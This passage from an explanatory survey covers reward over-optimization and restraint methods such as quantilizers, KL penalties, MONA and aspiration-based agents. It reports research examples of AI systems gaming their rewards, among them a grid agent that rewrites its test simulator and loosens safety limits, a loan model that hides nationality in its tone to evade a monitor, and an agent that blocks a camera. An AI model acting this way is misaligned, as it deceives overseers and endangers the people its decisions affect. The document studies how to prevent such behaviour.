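Over-optimization can also occur without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found it in some newer methods that train a language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the true objective. The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a best-of-n curve fitted about equally well, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall that both curves describe. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse.

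*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the rise and fall in true quality as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among a model's answers. That overstates the theorem of Khalaf and colleagues, which limits true quality to at most one turning point. Quality can therefore rise and then fall, rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The maximizer is better if quality rises throughout, so restraint lowers quality in that case. If quality falls throughout, the best system does not use the score at all.

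Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of training data affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt, and found the number of answers at which the gold score peaked.

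Peak height grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. For noise-free labels, this formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak height, though for the smallest proxy the plain logarithm fit about as well. Growth is slow either way. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, raises the square root of the logarithm by only 40%. A rival that buys more comparisons can therefore raise the peak only slightly.

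Their theory explains the slow growth. It treats the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the designer allows a KL divergence of K and has M comparisons, the true gain is at most

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. More optimization raises this ceiling only until K reaches the second term. After that, the designer has used up what the comparisons can reveal about quality. Aouad and colleagues have yet to test the rule with human preferences or with models that they actually train against the proxy.

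### Catastrophe and the Goldilocks result

In these experiments, the worst outcome is a bad answer. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask what would happen if an extremely capable optimizer acted in the world. Their agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. The objective is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent brings them about.

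The main example is a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its score depends on how few outages occur and whether its code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages and rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This improves its score but raises the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

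Marklund and colleagues count an expected result as a catastrophe if it falls below a minimum safe value, which the designers choose between two benchmarks. The higher benchmark, the *contemporary value*, is the best expected result from an agent that knows nothing about the world or its designers' wishes, and is roughly how things stand before anyone deploys the AI. Such an agent will have little effect, good or bad. A humanoid robot with random controls, for example, falls over and lies there. The lower benchmark, the *primordial value*, is the best expected result from an agent that knows the world perfectly but pursues a goal unrelated to what its designers want. This agent may rearrange everything to suit its goal, and they take the primordial value to be far lower than the contemporary value.

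Their first theorem concerns how much the objective must convey about the designers' wishes to avoid this:

bits of information ≥ D / p.

Here p is the chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips. The first coin's probability of heads is the minimum safe value, and the second's is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the primordial results. Any single safe outcome will probably be unattainable, so p is small and dividing by it makes the requirement much larger. The objective must therefore identify many safe outcomes, so that the agent has alternatives.

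The theorem holds only under strong conditions. What the designers want must be independent of what the agent can attain. The value of each outcome must also be an independent draw, so that knowing one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether the next one is. A second theorem relaxes the latter condition by sorting outcomes into groups of equal value, but knowing the value of one group still doesn't help predict the value of another.

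The amount of information the theorems require depends heavily on the numbers. If the minimum safe value is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest terabytes for each outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. But a terabyte is the length of a full description of one outcome, while D depends on how hard it is to single out any safe outcome. That takes few bits unless safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. Grouping outcomes could also greatly reduce the requirement, because p is close to 1 if an agent can almost always attain some outcome in the group "the grid works normally". Marklund and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all the outcomes in a group are attainable together or not at all.

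The most important result for restraint is a theorem called Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best of the ignorant policies. It then shifts its choices toward policies with higher proxy scores, but incurs a KL penalty for moving away from the start. The theorem is that, however few bits the objective may convey, some proxy and some positive amount of optimization pressure give an expected result above the contemporary value.

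The proof relies on optimizing the proxy only slightly. Suppose the agent starts with two equally likely policies, worth 0.6 and 0.4, for an average of 0.5. The proxy is mostly noise but contains a trace of the true objective, so on average it slightly favors the better policy. If a little optimization shifts the odds to 51–49 in that policy's favor, the average rises to 0.502. Slight optimization helps in this way whenever the starting policies differ in true value at least some of the time.

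Under the conditions of both theorems, a suitably restrained agent beats the starting point, while a full maximizer with the same modest information does worse than the minimum safe value. In that case, the first premise fails completely. However, the Goldilocks result establishes only that a suitable proxy and pressure exist. It doesn't apply to every proxy, or specify how much pressure to use or how large the gain will be. A gain of 0.002 would satisfy it. The starting point is also a very low standard for a commercial product, since a robot lying on the floor meets it. Marklund and colleagues accept that limiting an agent's capabilities limits its value, and they regard reducing the risk without losing that value as an open problem.

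### Discarding the very best-scoring options

A quantilizer keeps the highest-scoring plans, which are the wrong ones to keep if the highest scores are the least trustworthy. A designer could also exclude the very top, for example by drawing only from plans between the 99th and 99.99th percentiles.

In the purchasing example, the company does better if the agent drops its best-scoring plan. With q = 0.01, the agent chooses among 99 supplier switches and the fraud, which save an average of $140,800 on paper. Dropping the fraud, which scores best, lowers that average by $800, to $140,000. It also removes a 1% chance of losing $1 million, an expected loss of $10,000. The company therefore gains $9,200 on average, though it still gets the badly inspected parts.

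An ordinary quantilizer keeps the top-scoring plans because its guarantee assumes that nobody knows where the harm lies. A designer who doesn't know has no reason to think the best-scoring plan is worse than the next one, so dropping it only lowers the score. Cutting off the top makes sense for a designer who knows that the errors cluster there, and it weakens the general guarantee very little. In the example, the cut makes each remaining plan 101 times as likely as under the trusted source, instead of 100 times.

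If the top scores were accurate after all, the loss from dropping the top 0.01% of all plans depends on the tail of the quality distribution, as it did for restraint in general. The loss is almost zero if quality is uniformly distributed. With the Pareto distribution from the earlier table, the average falls from 20 to about 18.2, a loss of 9%.

Khalaf and colleagues tested a case that suits this remedy. They generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy agree with the true score everywhere except in the top 5%, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true one. With 50 draws, best-of-n has a 92% chance of drawing at least one answer from this faulty region, and whenever it does, it returns one. With about 50 or more draws, well-tuned soft best-of-n, which does not always return the top-scoring answer, raised the true score by about 10% over best-of-n. They did not test a hard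 cut, but the experiment shows that faults in a small region at the top can make the less greedy system better.

A designer who knew exactly how quality and errors were distributed would not need to choose at random. The designer could calculate the best percentile and always take the plan at that point. But small mistakes about the tails, which are the hardest part of a distribution to learn from data, can change the calculated percentile a lot. The cut also does not help with long tasks, where the guarantee still weakens with every further choice.

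### Can anyone locate the turning point?

Choosing an upper cut-off, a limit on d or a number of draws requires some idea of where quality starts to fall. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know this in advance. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Drawing on theorems by El-Mahdi El-Mhamdi and co-authors, they compare the tail of the true objective's distribution with the tail of the proxy error's. If the true objective has the heavier tail, the top-scoring options mostly score well because they are good, and optimization stays useful. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, the correlation between score and quality among the top options falls to zero, and further optimization achieves nothing. If the error's tail is heavier still, the correlation turns negative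 and further optimization does harm, in some cases without limit.

A designer would need to know the tail of the error to tell which case applies, but that requires the true objective in mathematical form, and a designer who had that would not need a proxy. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because human preferences leave so many ways for the error to grow. They conclude that developers should limit optimization on principle, for instance by stopping early enough to leave a safety margin.

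The claim that designers can't know where quality peaks is right for some tasks and too strong for others. A designer who can obtain true scores for a sample of outputs can measure the peak, as Khalaf and colleagues did. A manufacturer can run its purchasing agent for a few months at several settings and count the faulty parts. An electricity company can't run a similar test if finding the turning point means waiting for a blackout. Even where testing is possible, the "true" score is often only a better proxy. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that their gold model left out any gap between what the labels record and what people actually want, so even a carefully measured peak may lie past the point where actual quality starts to fall.

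A peak measured on average can also be wrong for a particular question. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proves that the possible loss from best-of-N eventually grows with the square root of N, and warns that the critical N "may be impossible to know" for a given prompt. The method it proposes guarantees a level of performance however many answers the system draws, so the developer no longer has to guess N. The developer must still choose how cautious to make the method, and the ideal setting depends on the size of the proxy's error, which is usually unknown.

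The theory of Aouad and colleagues narrows the range somewhat without using any true scores. With 300,000 comparisons, and if every answer were relevant to every prompt, the ceiling on the gain stops rising at a KL divergence of 13.3. They also prove that, with large amounts of data, a well-chosen dataset and proxy can come close to the ceiling up to a divergence of about 6.7, half that value. For best-of-n, these limits correspond to about 1.6 million and 2,100 answers. An actual proxy may well reach its turning point earlier, but a developer who stops optimizing at 13.3 gives up little, because in this model the data can't support a higher gain.

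Developers can also move the turning point by collecting fresh judgments as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add b × d × log k to the final true score. This assumes that a and b stay the same across rounds and that the rounds' distances sum to d. Marklund and colleagues suggest that agents should keep learning what their designers want while they work. A rival with a larger labeling budget could therefore optimize further without passing the turning point.

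If the turning point remains uncertain, the 2022 curve can show how much the uncertainty worsens results. Suppose a = 1, and b is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.2.

| Distance d | True gain if b = 0.1 | True gain if b = 0.2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.88 | 1.25 | 1.56 |
| 3.33 | 2.22 | 1.11 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 2.40 | 0.80 | 1.60 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 0 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 0 | −10 | −5 |

The peak could be at either 2.5 or 5, and the best choice is 3.33, which is below the midpoint. Stopping too soon can lose at most the whole gain, while going too far can do unlimited damage. Uncertainty about where the peak lies is therefore a reason to stop early.

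Stopping short can improve results on average and still sacrifice some of the possible gain. At d = 3.33, the system gives up 11% of the best possible gain whichever value of b is correct. A rival that continues to d = 5 does worse on average, but half the time it gains 2.5 and beats the cautious system. When the true objective has the heavier tail, there is no turning point, and everything a restrained system gives up is a real loss.

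A safety margin has the same difficulty, since nobody can measure a margin from a point they can't locate. Maier and colleagues can reply that a rough limit is better than none when the damage is irreversible. That argument is persuasive for the electricity grid but less so for the manufacturer. A developer that can't locate the turning point can't prove to a customer that a rival has passed it, and the customer may see only that the rival's proxy score is higher.

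## Two restraints tried in training language models

One common restraint in training language models is the KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving away from a reference model, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. Developers can remove the penalty by setting its strength, β, to zero. Several teams did this in 2025 and published their results, which give some evidence of what developers lose by using a restraint and why they drop it. Another restraint, MONA, has a clearer safety purpose, and its designers admit that it lowers the measured score.

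### What the KL penalty does

With the penalty, training maximizes

expected reward − β × KL divergence from the reference model.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, sets out a standard result about this objective. The best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the reference model) × e<sup>reward/β</sup>.

A large β keeps the model close to the reference, and a small one lets the reward dominate.

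Suppose a chatbot's reference model gives a good answer about half the time, which the reward model scores 1, and a dull answer the other half, which it scores 0. One time in a million, the reference model gives an absurd answer, which the reward model wrongly scores 2. The best model under this objective gives the absurd answer about 4% of the time at β = 0.1 and 99.9% of the time at β = 0.05. The protection can disappear within a narrow range of β, and a developer who can't recognize the absurd answer has no way to tell where that range is.

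The penalty became standard in training chatbots on human preferences. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that developers fit the reward model to people's judgments of the reference model's answers, so its scores are most accurate for similar answers. The penalty keeps the chatbot's answers close to the reference model's, which should limit over-optimization.

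The penalty has worked less well in tests than this reasoning suggests. Gao and colleagues gained no more from it than from stopping training early. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a similar test in which an AI judge supplied the reward. The researchers tried four penalty strengths, from 0.001 to 0.1, and no penalty at all. In every case, a stronger judge found similar *reward hacking*, meaning that the model earned high scores in ways its designers did not want. Because the penalty works this poorly, developers lose little by dropping it.

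### Why reasoning teams dropped it

Models that learn to reason usually train on problems with checkable answers. A program called a *verifier* compares the final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's code against tests, and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Liu and colleagues argue that such a verifier stays accurate however far the model moves from its reference, so the penalty is no longer needed. Dropping it also saves the memory and computation used to run the reference model during training, and might improve results.

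They trained a model with 7 billion parameters this way for 27 hours on eight graphics processors. It solved 43.3% of the problems in the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), up from 16.7% before training. They left out the penalty throughout by setting β = 0, so these figures don't show how much its absence contributed to the improvement.

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, gives a different reason for dropping the penalty. A model that learns to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway, so there is no point in penalizing the distance. The DAPO team raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME score from 30 to 50, ahead of the 47 that DeepSeek had reached with the same base model and twice as many training steps. But in its step-by-step breakdown, the team attributes all 20 points to other changes, such as skipping problems that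 the model always or never solves, so the gain from dropping the penalty is again unmeasured.

Other teams did isolate the penalty's effect. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) compares training with and without the penalty for a 7-billion-parameter model, and the version without it had the best average score and the most stable training. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes training a model with β = 0.001, then continuing from the same checkpoint with and without the penalty. When the penalty was kept, the model moved back toward the reference model and its AIME score barely improved. The Skywork team set β to zero for every model it released.

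In theory, such a small penalty should barely reduce performance. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time, the nearest model that always solves it has a KL divergence from the reference of log 100, or about 4.6. At β = 0.001, the penalty for that divergence is less than 0.005, compared with a reward of 1 for each correct answer. The performance loss the Skywork team saw probably comes from how training reaches a solution, since it changes real models much more than necessary.

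The loss can be small. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), when the penalty was removed, the standard algorithms became slightly more accurate on mathematics problems and gave longer answers, while the paper's own method became slightly less accurate and gave shorter ones.

### Collapsed training and faulty verifiers

Removing the penalty can ruin training on some tasks. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025) taught small models to answer questions about videos of rooms, such as which object is closest to a stool. Training easily collapsed at β = 0, but raising β to just 0.0001 prevented this. The researchers suspect this has to do with the nature of spatial problems.

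The tiny penalty did not stop reward hacking. When the researchers asked the model to write down what it observed before answering, it sometimes left the observations out. When they added a reward for length, the model padded its answers with empty tags. The penalty did keep training stable, which gives even developers with no interest in safety a reason to keep it.

*APO* (2025) reports a less extreme case, also with models that read images. The model without the penalty learned faster and scored higher at most points in training, but the model with it was more stable, improved steadily and kept more of its general abilities. A developer would drop the penalty here for a short training run but might keep it for a long one.

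The argument that a verifier makes the penalty unnecessary also depends on the verifier being right. That is a fair assumption for the DAPO team's mathematics problems, whose answers are all integers, but code can pass every available test and still be wrong.

The penalty gives only limited protection against a faulty verifier, because it doesn't change the ratio of correct answers to accepted errors. Suppose 20% of the reference model's answers are correct, 5% are wrong but accepted by the verifier, and 75% are rejected. The formula multiplies the probability of both kinds of accepted answer by the same factor, so correct answers stay four times as common as accepted errors whatever β is.

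| Penalty strength | Correct | Wrong but accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| β = 1 | 38% | 9.5% | 52.5% |
| β = 0.1 | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |

The strong penalty halves both the accepted errors and the correct answers compared with the weak penalty. As β approaches zero, the result becomes a quantilizer that keeps every accepted answer, with q = 0.25 in this example.

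*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves a more general limit. Everything a developer records during training would look the same if the correct answers and the wrong answers that the verifier accepted changed places, so an adjustment that reduces the errors in one case would reduce the correct answers in the other. No method that relies on this record alone, including a KL penalty, can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The developer needs extra information, such as audits of some accepted answers. Moya and colleagues tested audits on a language model whose reward was rising during training while its correctness fell. Correctness rose again when they added the audits.

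Actual training may not end at the formula's optimum. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a very small model to multiply single digits, using a verifier that accepted one wrong answer to each of 64 problems. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. When the accepted wrong answer was different for each problem, that share fell to 2.5% after training. When it was the same for every problem, the share averaged 16%, too close to the starting value to count as a clear rise, but at a higher learning rate it rose by 60 percentage points. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so rewarding an answer to one problem also makes that answer more likely on the others, and rejecting it makes it less likely.

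These results suggest that developers should put more effort into the verifier than into β. Li and colleagues compared pairs of repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors, and found that true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points within a pair. The better repairs removed errors that the model was already making across many problems.

A restraint can also improve results if it targets the right property. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained a language model alongside a second model that learned to tell human answers from machine ones. They rewarded the language model only for answers that passed the verifier, and gave larger rewards for those that looked human. In a bug-fixing task, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, about as much as with ordinary training, and the edits stayed as small as a human programmer's. Ordinary training taught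 the model to rewrite whole functions despite instructions not to. In a number puzzle with a deliberately faulty verifier, the new method raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, while ordinary training ended in reward hacking.

### A limit that a capable agent can get around

Even a strict KL limit may fail, because the reference model only imitates the people developers trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that the difference between the model and those people allows a capable agent to misbehave within the limit.

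In an unprecedented situation, a careful imitator of people must assign some probability to behavior that is absent from its data, especially if the behavior follows a simple rule. Reinforcement learning can then find that rule and exploit it. Suppose the imitator assigns a probability of one in a thousand to a person following the rule from now on. An agent that always follows the rule can then misbehave indefinitely while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays at or below log 1,000, or about 6.9.

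Their theorem shows that after any event happens for the first time, some policy can get as close as one likes to the highest expected reward while its KL divergence stays under a limit. The limit depends on the length of the computer programs needed to describe the reward, the event and a number that fixes how close the policy gets, so it is low when these are simple. It does not depend on how safely the people behaved. More training data helps only by making simple first-time events rarer, and does so extremely slowly.

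The theorem assumes an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, which no real computer can do, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. One copy played a teacher and another a student, and the teacher was rewarded for how positive the student's replies sounded. They first tried the usual fixed penalty, but either the penalty did not restrain the teacher once it found a high-scoring strategy, or the teacher never learned anything. They replaced the penalty with a strict limit of either 10 or 20 on the total KL divergence over a whole conversation.

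The teacher learned to stay silent and keep the student silent too, because each empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20, the teacher used much of its allowance at the start to establish the silence, and later switched from double to single spacing to fit more empty replies into the conversation. With a limit of 10, it established the silence only part of the time. An AI judge preferred the original model's teaching to the trained teacher's in 85% of comparisons with the limit of 10 and 89% with the limit of 20.

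A KL divergence of 10 corresponds to behavior that the reference model would produce about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers ignore their students even that often. The experiment is small, with three agents at each limit after the researchers discarded one that had learned too little, and silence is a mild failure. But it shows an agent using its KL allowance to make one simple switch, to silence, that ruins the rest of the conversation.

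If a KL limit barely reduces the reward, that may therefore be because the agent can get nearly all of it without breaking the limit. Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the people it imitates would give it. When those models differ, it asks a person for help. In theory, this rules out anything the people would never do. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to build it, and a product that keeps stopping to ask for help is harder to sell.

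### MONA: judging each step by itself

In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues object that distance from a reference model is not directly related to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. Their alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, was developed at Google DeepMind and limits how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent first writes the inspection checklist for new parts and then buys the parts. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with everything that follows. If a lax checklist lets cheaper parts through, the savings teach the agent to write lax checklists. Under MONA, each step earns only

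immediate reward + overseer's approval.

The overseer estimates how useful the checklist will be without seeing what happens afterward. The agent gets no reward for the later savings from a lax checklist, so it has no reason to learn the trick, even if the overseer would never have spotted it.

This removes the incentive for reward hacking that takes several steps, but the agent can still hack within a single step or try to impress the overseer. It still maximizes its score for each step, but not its score for the whole task.

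Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to solve it, earning most of its reward for passing its own tests. An AI judge checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, so that trivial code passed. It earned a high measured reward, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. The MONA model earned less measured reward but wrote better code. Both methods used the same feedback, and each had ten training runs.

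In the second setting, the model rewrote loan applications to remove each applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers invented the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to signal nationality through the tone of the rewritten text. It described a Welsh applicant as having very low debt and an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its performance fell sharply. The MONA model did not use nationality and scored about as well as possible without it.

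In the programming test, a buyer would prefer the MONA model once someone checked the code properly. In the loan test, the hacking model predicts the invented outcomes better, so a bank that looked only at its returns would choose it, and restraint would be a competitive disadvantage. The bank would accept the MONA model's lower score only if it cared about discrimination or feared its consequences.

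The third setting, *Camera Dropbox*, is a simple grid where an agent is supposed to push one box into a hole. The task ends when a camera detects the box going in. An agent that plans far enough ahead uses one box to block the camera and then collects the reward twice. MONA's agent did not learn to do this. Longer planning horizons made blocking the camera more likely, but they also helped the agent finish the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable.

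The researchers also built an auction in which they expected agents with ordinary training to collude. Those agents sometimes tried colluding but never did so consistently, so the auction could not show whether MONA prevents collusion.

### The price of good approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If approval instead reflects how an expert would carry on from each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert. How much performance MONA loses therefore depends on how much the overseer understands. Their example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with the help of a move that top players first took for a mistake. MONA would probably not have taught AlphaGo that move, because no overseer would have approved of it.

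Letting the overseer see outcomes is an obvious way to improve approval, but it can bring the hacking back. In the loan office experiment, the researchers based approval on the decisions a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The agent learned to hint at nationality in the summaries so the copy could use it. Approval therefore has to come from judgment made before the outcome is known, which is often worse and usually more expensive.

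*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a trained model gives the approval. Using the data released from the original training runs, Heath confirmed the original analysis. The agent with ordinary training hacked 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA and ideal approval, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two trained classifiers, one to recognize intended behavior and one to recognize hacking. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this failure to too little training, since the agent had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely succeeds at the intended task may not have learned to hack yet either. The experiment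 doesn't show how much learned approval would reduce capability after full training.

### Why developers keep or drop a restraint

In October 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote that all cutting-edge language models were trained with a KL penalty. By May 2025, several teams had dropped it, according to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's reasoning model. Two others, Light-R1 and Logic-RL, had kept it and also reported large improvements. Developers can quickly stop using a penalty once well-known recipes leave it out, even if it does little to hurt performance in some projects.

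Most of the decisions were about making training work, and restraint used for that purpose, like satisficing to save time, lasts only as long as it is useful. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write code for graphics processors, added a penalty to stop it from producing nonsense, but the reward stopped rising. Limiting the size of each training update instead prevented the nonsense without the slowdown. *KairosVL* (2026), which trained a model for data that change over time, kept the penalty for the first round of training and got better results by removing it for the second. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026), which used a model's own confidence as the reward, a penalty moderately reduced the collapse in performance.

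The penalty's removal is therefore weaker evidence for the argument from competition than it first appears. Liu and colleagues and the DAPO team considered errors in the reward and relied on checkable answers to avoid them, so they did not knowingly give up safety for a higher score. The danger is that other developers will copy the recipe for tasks with less reliable verifiers. Developers can quickly see from an ordinary benchmark how much the penalty slows learning, but they have to check true quality separately to see whether it prevented any harm. This makes them more likely to drop the penalty even without pressure from customers.

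MONA was designed for safety, but Farquhar and colleagues advise against using it on today's systems. They think developers can still catch and correct most reward hacking before it does serious damage, so the added safety isn't worth the lost performance. They recommend better monitoring for now, and MONA once systems become too capable for monitoring to work.

It is hard to know when that has happened, because an agent trained against a monitor may learn to hide its behavior, as the loan model did. The developer then sees fewer violations and has less reason to accept a lower score. Farquhar and colleagues allow for earlier use when even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable and nobody trusts the monitor to catch them all. A bank with a strict rule against using nationality could already meet those conditions.

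## Whether a well-chosen threshold makes restraint cheap

Farquhar and colleagues would keep MONA in reserve because it lowers performance. A restraint that cost almost nothing would not have to wait, and a designer might get one by putting the threshold where further improvement is hardly worth anything to the buyer. The restrained system would then do about as well as its rivals on everything buyers notice. This argument has four premises of its own:

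1. Many tasks have a level beyond which improvement is worth little.
2. The designer can find that level.
3. A system can reliably hit it.
4. The level stays put.

All four conditions hold for some tasks, such as ordering the right number of parts. But cases where they all hold are less common than the argument requires, and a threshold that satisfies all four can still allow dangerous plans.

### Small losses near a smooth peak

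The manufacturer has to decide how many parts to order at a time. Larger orders save on delivery charges but cost more to store. Suppose that at the best order size, delivery and storage each cost $10,000 a year. If the agent's orders are 10% larger than the best size, delivery costs $9,091 and storage costs $11,000, so the manufacturer loses $91 a year. If the orders are only 1% too large, the loss is about $1 a year, so an error a tenth as large causes about a hundredth of the loss.

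The same thing happens near any smooth peak. The slope at the top is zero, so a small step away from it costs roughly

½ × curvature × (distance from the best choice)<sup>2</sup>.

Economists call such losses second-order. In 1985, George Akerlof and Janet Yellen used the term *near-rational* for behavior by which a person or firm fails to maximize but loses only a second-order amount. They studied how such small private losses could add up to large effects on the whole economy. *Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* gives an example from a competitive market, in which some firms respond to rising demand by hiring and producing more. Each of these firms loses very little, but total output rises and falls with demand, which it would not do if every firm maximized.

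Restraint could benefit other people in the same lopsided way. If the manufacturer orders 10% more at a time, it pays an extra $91 a year and cuts the number of deliveries by 9%, along with the noise and exhaust that its neighbors put up with.

But the loss is this small only near the best amount, and a safety limit may be far from it. If the agent orders twice the best amount, the company loses $5,000. The three purchasing plans have no smooth peak. Savings jump from $80,000 to $140,000 to $220,000, and the last plan is a crime, so a restrained agent has to stop while savings are still rising steeply. Or suppose that every percentage point of inspection the company gives up saves it $1,000. An agent that keeps 10 points more inspection than its rival then saves $10,000 less, and one that keeps 20 points more saves $20,000 less. This loss grows in proportion to the restraint, so even a little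 restraint loses more than it would near a smooth peak. Tasks with heavy-tailed payoffs, such as looking for new drugs, also have no level at which an agent can stop and be confident of losing little.

### Contests where a small lead takes everything

Suppose two manufacturers bid for a carmaker's contract, and the carmaker simply takes the lower price. If one company's planning system gets the price down to $1,000,000 and the other's stops at $1,001,000, a difference of 0.1% decides who gets the whole contract. (A bidder who knows little about rival prices faces a smoother problem, since a slightly higher bid only slightly lowers the chance of winning.)

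Chance can reduce how much a slightly slower competitor loses, but it doesn't make the loss second-order. Suppose two trading programs race to buy the same underpriced shares, and the restrained program takes 1% longer. If random delays give the difference between their times a standard deviation of 10%, the restrained program still wins 46% of the races. If the standard deviation is 1%, it wins 16%, and at 0.1% it practically never wins. Even at 10%, being 2% slower reduces the chance of winning by about twice as much as being 1% slower. The stakes are higher in war if the side that strikes first can destroy the other's ability to retaliate.

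People satisfice in contests. Salant and Spenkuch (2026) compared a satisficing model with models of maximization on hundreds of millions of chess moves by highly experienced players, and the data supported satisficing. But the players' opponents, like the rivals of Simon's firms, probably worked under the same limits.

### Passing a target forward through time

The economics doesn't cover how to build a system that stops at the chosen level. Jobst Heitzig leads SatisfIA, a research project that designs agents around aspirations. In the simplest version, the designer sets a total that the agent must achieve on average over a series of steps whose results depend partly on chance.

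Suppose the manufacturer wants an average of 400 parts a week. A reliable supplier sells between 300 and 600 a week. A cheaper one has stock only half the time, and then sells between 400 and 1,000, so the agent can get an average of 200 to 500 a week from it. The target lies within both ranges, so the agent may choose either supplier.

If the algorithm chooses the cheaper one, it calculates that 400 lies two thirds of the way from 200 to 500. If the supplier has stock, the new target lies two thirds of the way from 400 to 1,000, which is 800. If it has none, the new target is zero. The average of 800 and zero is 400, as the manufacturer asked. The algorithm rescales the target in the same way at each later step, so the average stays correct to the end.

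When no single action has a range that includes the target, the agent picks at random between an action that falls short and one that overshoots. If it can order only 600 parts or none, it orders 600 two times out of three, for an average of 400.

In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024), Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and a colleague extended this to several measures at once. The designer specifies a region of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit, in any mix of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. For the purchasing agent, the region might be savings of $75,000 to $85,000 with at most 1% faulty parts. The method does not treat more savings as better, so the designer does not have to decide how to weigh savings against faulty parts.

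Dima and colleagues prove that the average results will fall inside the region if some policy can achieve that, the environment has a finite number of states and never returns to an earlier one, and the agent knows the probability of every outcome. The amount of calculation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions, which makes it practical for fairly large problems. However, the algorithm must first find a few reference policies whose results surround the target. This step has no proven limit on its running time, and only experiments suggest that it is fast.

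This helps with only part of the second premise. The algorithm can determine whether a target can be reached, but the designer still has to know which measures to include and where improvement stops being worth much. That is easy for an order of parts, but when the measure is a proxy, the designer again doesn't know where the turning point is.

The guarantee also covers only averages. A factory that gets 800 parts one week and none the next averages its target of 400 but stands idle every other week. Dima and colleagues suggest favoring actions that make the total less variable, though the more thorough method takes extra calculation.

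The agent also has to do more planning. With a single measure, the simplest reference policies are those with the highest and lowest possible totals, so the agent has to work out what a maximizer and a minimizer would each do before it takes its first step. A buyer might not mind paying for twice the planning, but the system would then already contain the maximizing plan, and someone could decide to use it.

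### Learning to hit a target

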